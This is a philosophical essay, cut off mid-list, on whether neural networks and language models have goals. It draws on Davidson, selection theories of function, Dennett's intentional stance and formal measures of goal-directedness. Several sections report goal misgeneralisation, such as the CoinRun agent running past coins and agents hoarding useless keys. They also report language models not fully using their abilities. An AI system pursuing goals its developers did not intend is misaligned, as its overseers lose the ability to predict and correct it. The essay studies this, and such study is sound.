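Davidson's *Mental Events* starts from three claims that seem to conflict. Mental events cause physical events, as when people's decisions helped sink the battleship *Bismarck*. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law that needs no "other things being equal" clause. But no strict law can predict or explain mental events. Davidson reconciles these claims by pointing out that laws apply to events only under certain descriptions. If a decision causes an arm to move, some strict law covers the two events. Only physics has strict laws, because too many things outside the mind affect what happens in it. So the decision must have a physical description, which makes it a physical event, even though no strict law links the word "decision" to any physical term.

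Davidson denies such laws because of how we ascribe attitudes. Suppose we define a man's belief that there is life on Mars in purely behavioural terms, as his answering "Yes" when someone asks him whether there is. His answer shows that he has the belief only if he understands English and means his "Yes" as an answer. Adding these conditions to the definition makes it mental again, and every further fix of this kind adds another mental condition. We cannot discover his beliefs one at a time, because each makes sense only alongside his other beliefs and his desires. So we look for an overall interpretation in which he is mostly consistent and mostly right, and we revise it as we learn more. If he were confused enough, he would have no beliefs at all. Davidson writes that "the constitutive ideal of rationality partly controls each phase" of interpretation.

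He explains "constitutive" by comparison with length. If one rod is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. If a test seemed to show that rod a is longer than b, b longer than c, and c longer than a, we would suspect the test or wonder whether the rods had changed shape, because measurements that broke the rule would hardly be measurements of length. Reasonable consistency plays a similar role when we ascribe beliefs to someone. Physics has constitutive principles too, but rationality is not one of them, so a neuroscientist describing a woman's neurons doesn't have to make her out to be reasonable.

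Suppose someone proposes the bridge law that a person believes it is raining if and only if her brain is in state P. A scan shows that her brain is in state P, but everything she says and does makes better sense if she thinks it is dry. Davidson holds that we must always be ready to adopt the better interpretation, so the law could never be strict.

This argument differs from the one about multiple realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Anomalous Monism* notes that functionalists such as Fodor base irreducibility on the variety of physical realisers, whereas Davidson bases it on rationality. If all minds had the same kind of brain, Fodor's argument would fail but Davidson's would still apply. Davidson grants that some physical predicate might be true of exactly the same events as a mental predicate, though constructing it might require "a lengthy and uninstructive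 alternation". He denies only that the match would be a law. Kim's local reductions, which use separate bridge laws for each species or network design, therefore answer Fodor but not Davidson.

It is harder to say why the argument should work. The interdependence of beliefs cannot be the reason, because measuring length also depends on a whole system of measurements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* discusses Kim's reconstruction of the argument. Suppose it is a necessary truth that anyone who believes p, and believes that p entails q, also believes q, because we would not ascribe the first two beliefs to someone who lacked the third. If bridge laws tied these beliefs to brain states, a physical law would explain why the third belief accompanies the others. But physical laws could have been different, so a necessary truth would depend on a law that is not necessary.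 *Anomalous Monism* objects that Kim has given Davidson a strict psychological law, which Davidson says does not exist. John McDowell suggests that nobody could write down everything rationality requires, so there is nothing exact for a physical law to match. This is plausible for practical judgement, but Davidson doesn't say it.

Even if Davidson's argument succeeds, it leaves room for a naturalistic account of goals in simple systems, provided something other than rationality can supply the standard of success. Davidson accepts that a rough link between a mental and a physical kind of event is often a good reason to expect the link to hold in further cases, and a rough link is the most anyone could hope to find in the maze network. His argument also requires a web of attitudes that an interpreter can make coherent. A chatbot that plans and argues may have such a web, but the maze policy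 has at most a few states that anyone would want to interpret.

### Functions that come from selection

Biologists already use such a standard when they say an organ is malfunctioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Joe, whose diseased pineal gland cannot secrete the hormone melatonin but still has the function of secreting it. On the most popular explanation, a thing's function is whatever things of its type were selected for doing. Joe has a pineal gland because his ancestors' glands secreted melatonin, and that remains true when his own stops working.

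Larry Wright proposed an early version in the 1970s. He said the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. But suppose a man grabs a live electric pole and cannot let go because of the current. His grip lets the current flow, and he is still gripping because it does, so the definition makes this the function of his grip, though nobody would call it that. The definition also has trouble explaining why the function of Joe's gland is to make melatonin, since his gland makes none. Karen Neander therefore defined an organ's function as what organs of that type did that helped its owner's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for it. Ruth Millikan's theory allows for other kinds of selection, including the selection of ideas and practices that people copy from one another.

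Papineau uses selection to determine what a desire is for, because its effects alone are not enough. A desire for ice cream leads to eating ice cream, but also to sticky fingers and spending money. If a desire were for whatever it brought about, it would be for all of these, and it could never lead to a result its owner did not want. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the desire would be for one effect or another or another. On Papineau's view, a desire is for the effect that led evolution or learning to favour it. This need not be the effect that evolution ultimately favours. Natural selection preserves whatever helps to pass on genes, but people pursue warmth, sex and chocolate ice cream, which correlate only fairly well with passing on genes.

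Nicholas Shea adds a second condition. He calls an outcome a task function of a system if the system produces it robustly, from a range of starting points and in a range of conditions, and if producing it in the past helped to establish the disposition to produce it. This can happen through natural selection, through learning from feedback, or because the outcome helped an organism survive. A mountain chickadee, for example, can start from many places and find the food it has hidden, partly because finding food has kept it alive and taught it where to look. Shea allows deliberate design to substitute for this history. He means the account to cover representations simpler than a person's conscious beliefs and desires, so it suits small networks rather well.

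### Applying the theory to training

For a learned system, the relevant history is training. A simplified version of the rule that adjusts a policy's weights in reinforcement learning is:

Δθ = α · A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) for the probability of taking action a in situation s, and α for the step size. The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. A measures how much better the outcome was than expected. The update makes the action more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative.

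We can adapt the theory to learned systems by saying that a system has outcome Z as its selected goal if it has a disposition that tended to produce Z in training, and training strengthened or preserved the disposition because it produced Z. The conditions in this definition do not use "goal", "success" or any related word. The definition applies to any hardware, and it allows for failure, since a disposition that produced Z in training may not produce it later. It also does not require a population of competing networks if, as Justin Garson has argued, keeping some things in preference to others can count as selection even when nothing is copied.

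The definition also works reasonably well for systems trained in several rounds. A penguin's flippers evolved from wings that were used for flying, but flying is no longer their function, so some philosophers define functions by recent selection. By the same reasoning, if a chatbot acquired a habit because it helped predict text, but later training preserved the habit because users liked the results, pleasing users would be the better candidate for a goal.

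However, several outcomes usually satisfy the definition at once. When a policy in a maze turns left, the turn leads to the cheese, the cheese triggers the reward, and the reward strengthens the disposition to turn. Training kept the disposition both because it led to the cheese and because it led to the reward. Many systems have further links, and these matter when changed conditions break the chain.

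### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, broke such a chain in CoinRun, a simple video game. The player's character starts at the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to a coin. Touching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10, which is the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot simply memorise a route. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the researchers put it in random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

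In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and measured how much the coin mattered. They trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels and tested it on 50,000 others with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. This may not show partial success, because a crude program that chose at random among three ways of moving right got the coin 55.50% of the time by bumping into it. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. In one level the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin may have had some slight influence.

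When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the tests, and more randomisation reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from a replication, in which agents trained with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere, including places where no coin had been during training.

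The coin had always stood beside a wall, so the original agent might have been heading for the wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time it went straight through and kept moving right. The training method also uses a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The critic and the part of the agent that chose its moves had apparently learned to favour different things, neither of which was the coin.

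Langosco and colleagues count this as goal misgeneralisation, which Armstrong and colleagues define using two reward rules. Here, R rewards getting the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. In the training levels, the agent behaves like one that is good at pursuing either reward, but in the altered levels it behaves only like one that is good at pursuing R′.

This way of identifying a goal resembles Davidson's method of interpretation, since it chooses the goal that makes the behaviour look sensible. We could also say that the agent was after coins but could not recognise one away from the wall. The permeable wall counts against this reading to some extent, because the agent did not stop even where the coin used to be. Still, if we always choose the goal that makes a system look competent, we will rarely find one failing at its goal.

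### Flies, black dots and yellow lines

Fodor raised the same difficulty for selection with the example of a frog, which critics of arguments about AI scheming have since borrowed. Frogs snap at flies, but also at small dark pellets flicked past them. Where frogs evolved, almost every small, dark, moving thing was an insect. A disposition to snap at flies would have fed frogs just as well as a disposition to snap at black dots, so Fodor concluded that selection could not have favoured one over the other. If so, we cannot use the theory to decide whether a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes the general problem as a theory allowing several contents for a mental state where science and common sense allow only one.

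Millikan asks what had to be true for snapping to help the frog. The object had to be food, since frogs that caught only inedible dots would have starved. On her view, then, a frog that swallows a pellet has made a mistake. Neander looks at what the frog's visual system responds to, which is anything small, dark and moving. On her view, the visual system has worked properly, and the frog goes hungry because someone has tampered with its surroundings.

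The CoinRun agent is easier to study than the frog because the researchers wrote the reward program and can change the levels. The program rewarded the agent for touching the coin. An agent would have received a reward of 10 for touching a coin halfway along a level, and nothing for reaching the end of a level with no coin there. Millikan's reasoning implies that the agent's goal was the coin. Neander's approach is to look at what guided the agent's movements, and the tests suggest that it was disposed to go right wherever the coin was.

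In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, even a complete record is not enough to determine whether the agent failed. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The rewarded object had always been both yellow and a line, so training gave the agent no reason to treat one feature as more important. Langosco and colleagues say that this is goal misgeneralisation *if* the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. Whether the agent failed therefore depends on which feature the designers had in mind, and they could have had either in mind without changing the training.

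### Whether a network can acquire the wrong goal

We have at least four ways to identify the goal of the CoinRun agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Which one we use determines whether the agent succeeds or fails when it runs past a coin and reaches the end.

| What fixes the goal | The goal | Running past the coin to the end |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward program paid for | Touching the coin | Failure |
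| What guided the agent's movements | Moving right | Success |
| An outcome that training favoured and that the agent still reaches reliably in altered levels | Getting to the right-hand end | Success |
| What the designers intended | Touching the coin | Failure |

If the goal is whatever the program rewarded, this agent must have the right goal and be bad at achieving it. Under this theory, a goal could still be wrong if the designers wrote a reward rule that did not match their wishes, because training would then select for something they did not want. But the theory rules out goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent learns the wrong goal even though the reward rule is correct.

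This reading also has a problem with prediction. Suppose two teams train identical networks on the same levels in the same order, with the same random numbers. One team's program rewards touching the coin, and the other's rewards reaching the spot at the right-hand end where the coin is placed in training. The rewards arrive at the same moments in both runs, so the updates are the same and the finished networks have identical weights. In a level with the coin halfway along, both networks run past it. On this reading, the first has failed and the second has succeeded. That verdict is consistent with physicalism and resembles the one about Joe's gland, where history determines what counts as failure. But the difference doesn't help anyone predict what either network will do next.

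Moving right was itself a cause of the reward. It took the agent to the coin in every training level, so training favoured it as a means. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests how an agent can come to pursue such a means even when it doesn't lead to reward. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the tests there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless, yet the agent went out of its way to collect them all before it opened the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it had already collected.

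So selection leaves us with a list of candidates, and we can use Shea's robustness requirement to choose among them. In the altered CoinRun levels, the agent reliably goes to the end but gets the coin barely more often than a program that cannot see it. Reaching the end is therefore the outcome that training favoured and that the agent still pursues. Since the designers intended something else, we can say that it acquired the wrong goal. By the same test, an agent trained with coins in varied places has getting the coin as its goal. Researchers give these same verdicts, which help to predict behaviour in new levels.

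But someone has to decide which conditions count toward robustness. In the training levels alone, the system gets the coin just as robustly as it gets to the end. If we require success in a very wide range of conditions, the goal becomes whatever the system does reliably, so it can rarely fail. Defining the goal by the history of selection makes failure possible but predicts little about what the system will do in new conditions. Adding robustness improves the predictions but leaves less room for failure. A theory that combines the two has to trade predictive power against room for failure, and the facts about the network do not determine how.

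Armstrong and colleagues repaired the agent by adding information its training data lacked about which of two goals was correct. Their algorithm examined pictures from the altered levels without any rewards attached and produced two candidate reward rules, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person could then look at a typical picture for each rule and say which was correct. After further training on the chosen rule, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The person's choice settled which goal the new agent should have, but it did not reveal which goal the original agent had.

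### Tugby's objection to reduction

Some philosophers think that goals cannot be defined in terms of behaviour and mechanism. In *The property of goal-directedness*, Tugby (2024) criticises a family of theories that Ernest Nagel and others developed in the mid-twentieth century. On these theories, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is both plastic (it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes) and persistent (it compensates for disturbances along the way). A falcon hunting in a field is an example. Unlike selected functions, plasticity and persistence depend on how the system works now, so a designer's intentions do not determine its goal. For example, a weapon could be organised to kill innocent people whatever its designer intended.

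The difficulty comes from systems that never reach their goals. A cat crouches at a mousehole, but no mouse appears. Its behaviour so far fits the goal of catching a mouse, but also the goal of catching a bird. (A proof even shows that an agent's behaviour, together with a preference for simple explanations, does not determine what the agent prefers.) The obvious remedy is to add that the cat *would* pursue and catch a mouse if one came out.

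Tugby argues that such "would" statements fail for goals in the way they fail for dispositions such as fragility. Suppose the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment the mouse appeared, and the cat would lose interest in the mouse. The statement is then false, although the cat was waiting for a mouse. We could require the cat to keep the relevant psychological state, but other cases remain. A bird of prey might try to kill its prey but, confused by shadows, always miss slightly and only wound it. Its behaviour would suggest that it aimed to wound. A "would" statement can also be true when the cat lacks the corresponding goal. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that is not why it is crouching there. If we try to exclude everything that could interfere, we need either an endless list or the empty claim that the cat would succeed unless something stopped it.

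Tugby takes the failure of past analyses as a reason to consider goals irreducible, but does not claim to have proved that no analysis could work. Having a goal might be a power, a real property that is by its nature directed at some result, whether or not the result ever happens. A system that fails would then have a power it does not manage to exercise. Such a power might still depend on simpler powers of the system's parts, so the view requires nothing supernatural.

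These counterexamples are convincing against attempts to *define* goals by what a system would do. They are weaker against reduction in general, because a bridge law, like the one for temperature, need not be a definition. The powers view also gives researchers no new way to find out which goal a network has. To find out whether the CoinRun agent has a power directed at coins or one directed at the right, we still have to move the coin and make the wall permeable. Tugby's bird is still a useful warning, because a network with consistently distorted perception could behave in every test as if it had a goal it does not have, and more behavioural tests might never expose the mistake.

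### "Good" and "misaligned"

None of these accounts implies that a system *ought* to achieve its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such functional norms are descriptive. They let us say that Joe's gland is malfunctioning, but we need a further premise to conclude that anyone should do something about it. Tugby's *Teleology* leaves open whether saying that something has a function involves a value judgement, because the answer depends on difficult issues in ethics. People who call an AI system "misaligned" often mean it as a value judgement, and philosophers have long disputed whether such judgements could state natural facts.

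G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that goodness could not be identified with any natural property, such as being pleasant. We can understand that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" meant "pleasant", Moore thought, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. The argument works against definitions, but it does not rule out identities that people discover. Water is H₂O, even though someone in 1700 could sensibly have asked whether it was.

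The Cornell realists, including Richard Boyd and Nicholas Sturgeon, built on this reply by applying broad naturalism to ethics. They hold that moral properties are natural because they help to explain what happens, whether or not they can be reduced to the properties that other sciences study. Sturgeon's best-known example is that Hitler's moral depravity helps to explain what he did. Boyd compares goodness to a biological species, which he treats as a cluster of features that tend to occur together and support one another. On his account, "good" refers to whatever cluster regulates our use of the word.

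Horgan and Timmons object with the story of Moral Twin Earth, where a different cluster regulates people's use of "good". On Boyd's account, they and we would be using the word to talk about different things. But if they called an action good and we called it bad, we would seem to be disagreeing. The objection is much less troubling for goals. If another community used "goal" for something other than what a system's history and dispositions favour, we could reasonably treat that as a difference in vocabulary.

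Frank Jackson argues that moral properties cannot be irreducible, because supervenience already guarantees a descriptive equivalent. His argument starts from the claim, which Moore shared, that moral properties supervene on properties we could describe without moral words. Take every possible right act and describe it, with its circumstances, completely in non-moral terms. Call the descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on. Any act that fits one of them must be right, since it matches a right act in every non-moral respect, and every right act fits one of them. So, necessarily:

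x is right ↔ x is D₁ or D₂ or D₃ or …

Jackson adds that properties that necessarily belong to exactly the same things are the same property. It follows that rightness is a descriptive property, even if no one could write out the list.

Critics can reject the last step. Having equal sides and having equal angles necessarily go together in a triangle, but they seem to be different properties. Another reply, which draws on McDowell, is that the list may be shapeless. Without our moral concepts, the acts on it might have nothing in common that would let us extend it to a new case. Similarly, Davidson denied that supervenience makes reduction by law or definition possible, and he used moral properties as his example. Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answer that people learn to use "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, so there must be a pattern to pick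 up. That is a good point, but the pattern might be visible only to people who share certain concerns, as jokes have something in common for those who find them funny.

Jackson's construction would work equally well for goals, since they too supervene on physical facts, and a list of every possible physical system with the goal of getting coins would be no more useful to a researcher than a list of every right act. But for goals, we have a reasonable suggestion about what the items on the list share, which is that training or some other process favoured a disposition because it led to coins, and the system still tends to get coins when conditions change. We can check this without deciding whether coins are worth having. The suggestion is imprecise about which conditions count, and it may not extend to the beliefs and desires that concerned Davidson. But two people who agreed on the conditions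 could settle whether a run was a success by the agent's own goal, even if they disagreed about nearly everything in ethics.

"Misaligned" can therefore mean that a system's goal differs from the one its developers intended, which evidence about the system and its developers could show. It can also mean that the goal is bad, or contrary to what people ought to value, and showing this requires an ethical premise as well as evidence. The CoinRun agent was misaligned in the first sense, but it harmed nobody by running past a coin.

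## Goals as patterns in behaviour, and how they are measured

Langosco and colleagues worked out the CoinRun agent's goal mainly by moving the coin and watching where the agent went. On one influential view, having a goal consists in behaving in a way that fits a certain kind of pattern, so a researcher who has found the pattern has found the goal itself, not just evidence of it. This view would remove the need for a bridge law between goals and weights, but its defenders would have to explain how a pattern in the behaviour differs from one that the observer has made up.

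### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. In the physical stance, we calculate from the thing's make-up and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its makers built it to do, as we do when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its surroundings, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act sensibly in light of both.

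The intentional stance is more useful for some systems than others. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three examples. We gain nothing by supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "it keeps the room warm" is about as simple as "it turns on the heating when the room is cold". The stance does help with a network that plays the board game Go, even if the network reacts to each position without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than the mechanical description, which is an enormous list of weights. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the stance is also becoming more useful for AI agents. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

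Dennett rejects the complaint that the intentional stance is only a workaround for people who can't do the physics. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he imagines Martians who can do the physics. They see stockbrokers as clouds of particles and can predict, days ahead, the ink marks that will record the closing price of the Dow Jones index. Dennett holds that if the Martians never saw the brokers as people with beliefs and desires, they would still be missing "something perfectly objective", the patterns that let the rest of us predict and generalise.

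### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to say what makes such a pattern objective. He thinks beliefs deserve the same kind of respect as centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, and there may be no matter there, but physicists are right to take it seriously because it helps them describe real forces. The centre of the smallest sphere containing every sock Dennett has ever lost is defined just as exactly, but nobody should care about it. His position is between Fodor's, that the pattern must be a pattern of structures in the brain, and Richard Rorty's, that it exists only in the eye of the beholder.

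His test for a real pattern comes from information theory. Suppose that a picture consists of 900 black or white dots in vertical bars, and that a faulty printer has changed some of them. We could send the picture to a friend dot by dot, which takes 900 bits. We could also send the rule "ten black, then ten white, and so on", followed by a list of exceptions. If there are few exceptions, the second message is much shorter. If the printer has scrambled the picture completely, the list of exceptions is so long that the rule saves nothing. Dennett's criterion is that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full listing, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description. In symbols, a rule H captures a real pattern in data x if

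L(H) + L(x | H) < L(x)

where L(H) is the length of the rule, L(x | H) the length of the corrections it needs, and L(x) the length of the plain listing.

We can try this on the maze network. To keep the sums simple, suppose that each of the 5,239 runs ended with a left or right turn, one leading to the cheese and the other to the corner, and that the cheese was on the left half the time. We count every run that missed the cheese as a turn to the corner. Our friend already has pictures of the mazes and only needs to know the turns.

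| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every turn | 0 | 5,239 | 5,239 |
| "Towards the cheese", with 1,498 exceptions | 100 (a guess) | about 4,530 | about 4,630 |
| The statistical model based on three distances, with 922 exceptions | 200 (a guess) | about 3,520 | about 3,720 |

By this test, the goal of reaching the cheese is a real pattern in the record, though not a strong one, since it saves only about an eighth of the message. In a record of only 100 runs with the same success rate, the exceptions would take about 90 bits and the rule another 100, so the goal would save nothing. The statistical model does better than the plain goal, but it also refers to the cheese, through one of its distances. The network's weights would be a far longer description, at 56 million bits (sixteen bits per weight). Even if they removed every exception,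 they would give a shorter message than the goal only after about 65 million runs.

Code length does not always select one pattern. "Towards the corner, with 3,741 exceptions" is exactly as long as "towards the cheese, with 1,498", because in our simplified record the exceptions to one rule are the cases that fit the other. Similarly, one observer might say that the policy wants the cheese but loses track of it at a distance, and another that it wants the corner but nearby cheese distracts it. If the two rules fail equally often, they are equally good compressions. Dennett accepts that two interpreters could attribute different beliefs and desires to the same person, and even predict different behaviour, without any deeper fact that makes one of them right. Each would have found a real pattern and treated part of the other's as noise.

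### Agents and devices

Several groups have since turned the intentional stance into mathematics. Orseau and colleagues did so by comparing two families of hypotheses about an object that moves around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. A "device" follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. With 24 possible situations and four moves, there are about 3 × 10¹⁴ such tables. An "agent" has one of the balloons as its goal and usually, but not always, takes a best step towards it. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

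P(agent | path) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where each M is the probability of the observed path, averaged over all the hypotheses in that family.

A probability P can also be expressed as a code length, because an ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an event with that probability. The table converts some of the results into bits.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to a balloon | 26 | 16 |
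| To a balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would have been enough | 121 | 104 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | 93 | 44 if goals can change, 133 if they cannot |
| 100 random steps | 204 | 208 |

The ten-bit advantage in the first row makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The wandering path in the second row still counts as an agent's, because chance and simple reflexes would hardly ever lead to that balloon. Listing 100 random steps directly takes 200 bits, since choosing among four directions takes two bits per step, so neither family captures a real pattern in the last row. The method also classified objects that ran in circles or followed walls as devices.

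These verdicts depend on what the two families contain. In the third row, whether the path is classed as an agent's or a device's depends on whether the observer allows goals to change. The choice of devices matters too. If a device can be any computer program, and shorter programs are treated as more probable, one of those programs plans routes to balloons. A "device" can then do whatever an agent does, and the agent hypothesis can never have an advantage greater than the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues suggest ways round this, such as penalising programs that take a long time to run. They call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the observer's prior knowledge as well as the path.

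### Whether the system would adapt

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe has ideal "behaviour" for stopping the water, but only by accident. Compression also fails when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, because a one-bit description cannot be shortened. They propose instead that a system is an agent if changing the effects of its actions would change its policy. The rock fails this test because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

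Their main example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. 75% of the time it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. If the ice is then made so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four, left becomes the better choice, again by 0.70 to 0.30. A mouse that switches to left after some practice on the new ice was choosing right *because* of where that led, while one that keeps choosing right was not, however well it did before. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to work out which parts of a system are decisions and which outcomes those decisions serve.

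A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do this, so the thermostat *together with* its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. The policy can't adapt once training ends and the weights are fixed, so the agent is the policy together with its training.

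This seems right for the maze network. If an engineer swapped the controls for left and right, the policy would presumably keep choosing "left" when the cheese was on the left, and so move away from it. It responds to where the cheese is, which it can see, but not to the effects of its own moves. The same may not be true of language models, which can change their answers when a user tells them that the controls have been swapped, although their weights stay the same. The definition also fits the selection theories of goals, because under it much of a simple system's direction towards a goal comes from the process that created the system.

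### How well a goal predicts a decision

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, return to Dennett's idea but replace the choice between agent and device with a scale. A decision is goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict it by supposing that it optimises that function. To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, they consider every level of success that a policy could reach. For each level they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the model assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does. The score is

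MEG_U(π) = max over π\* of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π\*(D | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here U is the utility function, π is the system's actual policy, and π\* ranges over the model policies just described. The sum is over the system's decisions D, each made from information s with n options. The first logarithm measures how well the best model policy predicts the decision, and the second measures how well a random guess would predict it. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

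Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess scores ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Our simplified maze policy, which succeeds 71.4% of the time, scores about 0.09 per fork. This is the saving we found by counting bits, measured in nats instead of bits and before subtracting the length of the rule.

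MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility function doesn't change the score, and that the score is zero when the decision can't affect the outcome. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, though they point out that one could add a minus sign for such cases. They also prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate state, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. For example, if a robot can earn a reward only by opening a certain door, it will score at least as high for opening the door as for earning the reward, so the score alone can't show that the door is only a means.

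The score also depends heavily on which outcomes we choose to measure. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same question is perfectly "goal-directed" towards producing that answer, but we learn nothing from this. If a system has a goal that nobody has measured, its score may be misleadingly low. The score also depends on the conditions. In the original CoinRun levels, an agent that goes right would look about equally directed at the coin and at the end wall, and we can tell the two apart only by altering the levels. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as a measure of evidence, and say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goals.

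### How fully language models use their abilities

A system that does badly at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, set out to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and score it as

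GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that random stacking gives a tower of 15 cm, a model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm. Its score is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a text-based world with three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error, typically of 10%. In one task it had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks. To assess its ability, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the task 10,000 times to see what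 tower it would choose if it estimated every block that well. A second task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the program replaced a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted it with passages from Wikipedia. The fourth task combined all of these. The researchers did 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

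No model seemed to fully use its abilities in the two tasks that involved measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall was uncertain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results but did not close the gap. These models are now old, so the more lasting finding is that they ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This suggests that the score measures something about the model and not only about the task.

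Even so, it measures only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a model also trained to keep its answers short might skip measurements for the sake of brevity. A low score could therefore mean a weak commitment to the goal in the prompt or a strong commitment to another one.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar ambiguity in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares towards a goal square. It chose fewer of the best moves as the grids grew larger and the walls denser, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, so it was not relying on accidental features of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. The researchers then removed the door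 and left the key. The model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its few wasted moves were towards it. These moves would be the same whether the model wanted keys, like the chest-opening agent of Langosco and colleagues, or wanted only the goal square and expected keys to be useful.

Other recent work grades goals by how firmly a system holds them. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that puts purely reactive systems at the lowest level. The next level is for systems that can restate a goal but are easy to redirect, and the one after that is for systems that keep a goal throughout a single context. It is useful to know how firmly an AI agent holds a goal, but the tester has to know which goal to look for.

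### Goals and irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the ambiguity is quite general. They model an agent's behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer knows the agent's policy π for every possible situation and looks for a pair (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

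Any reward function will do, if we pair it with a suitably strange planner. The natural remedy is to prefer the simplest pair, but that lets in three absurd ones:

- The planner produces π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is always zero. The agent wants nothing.
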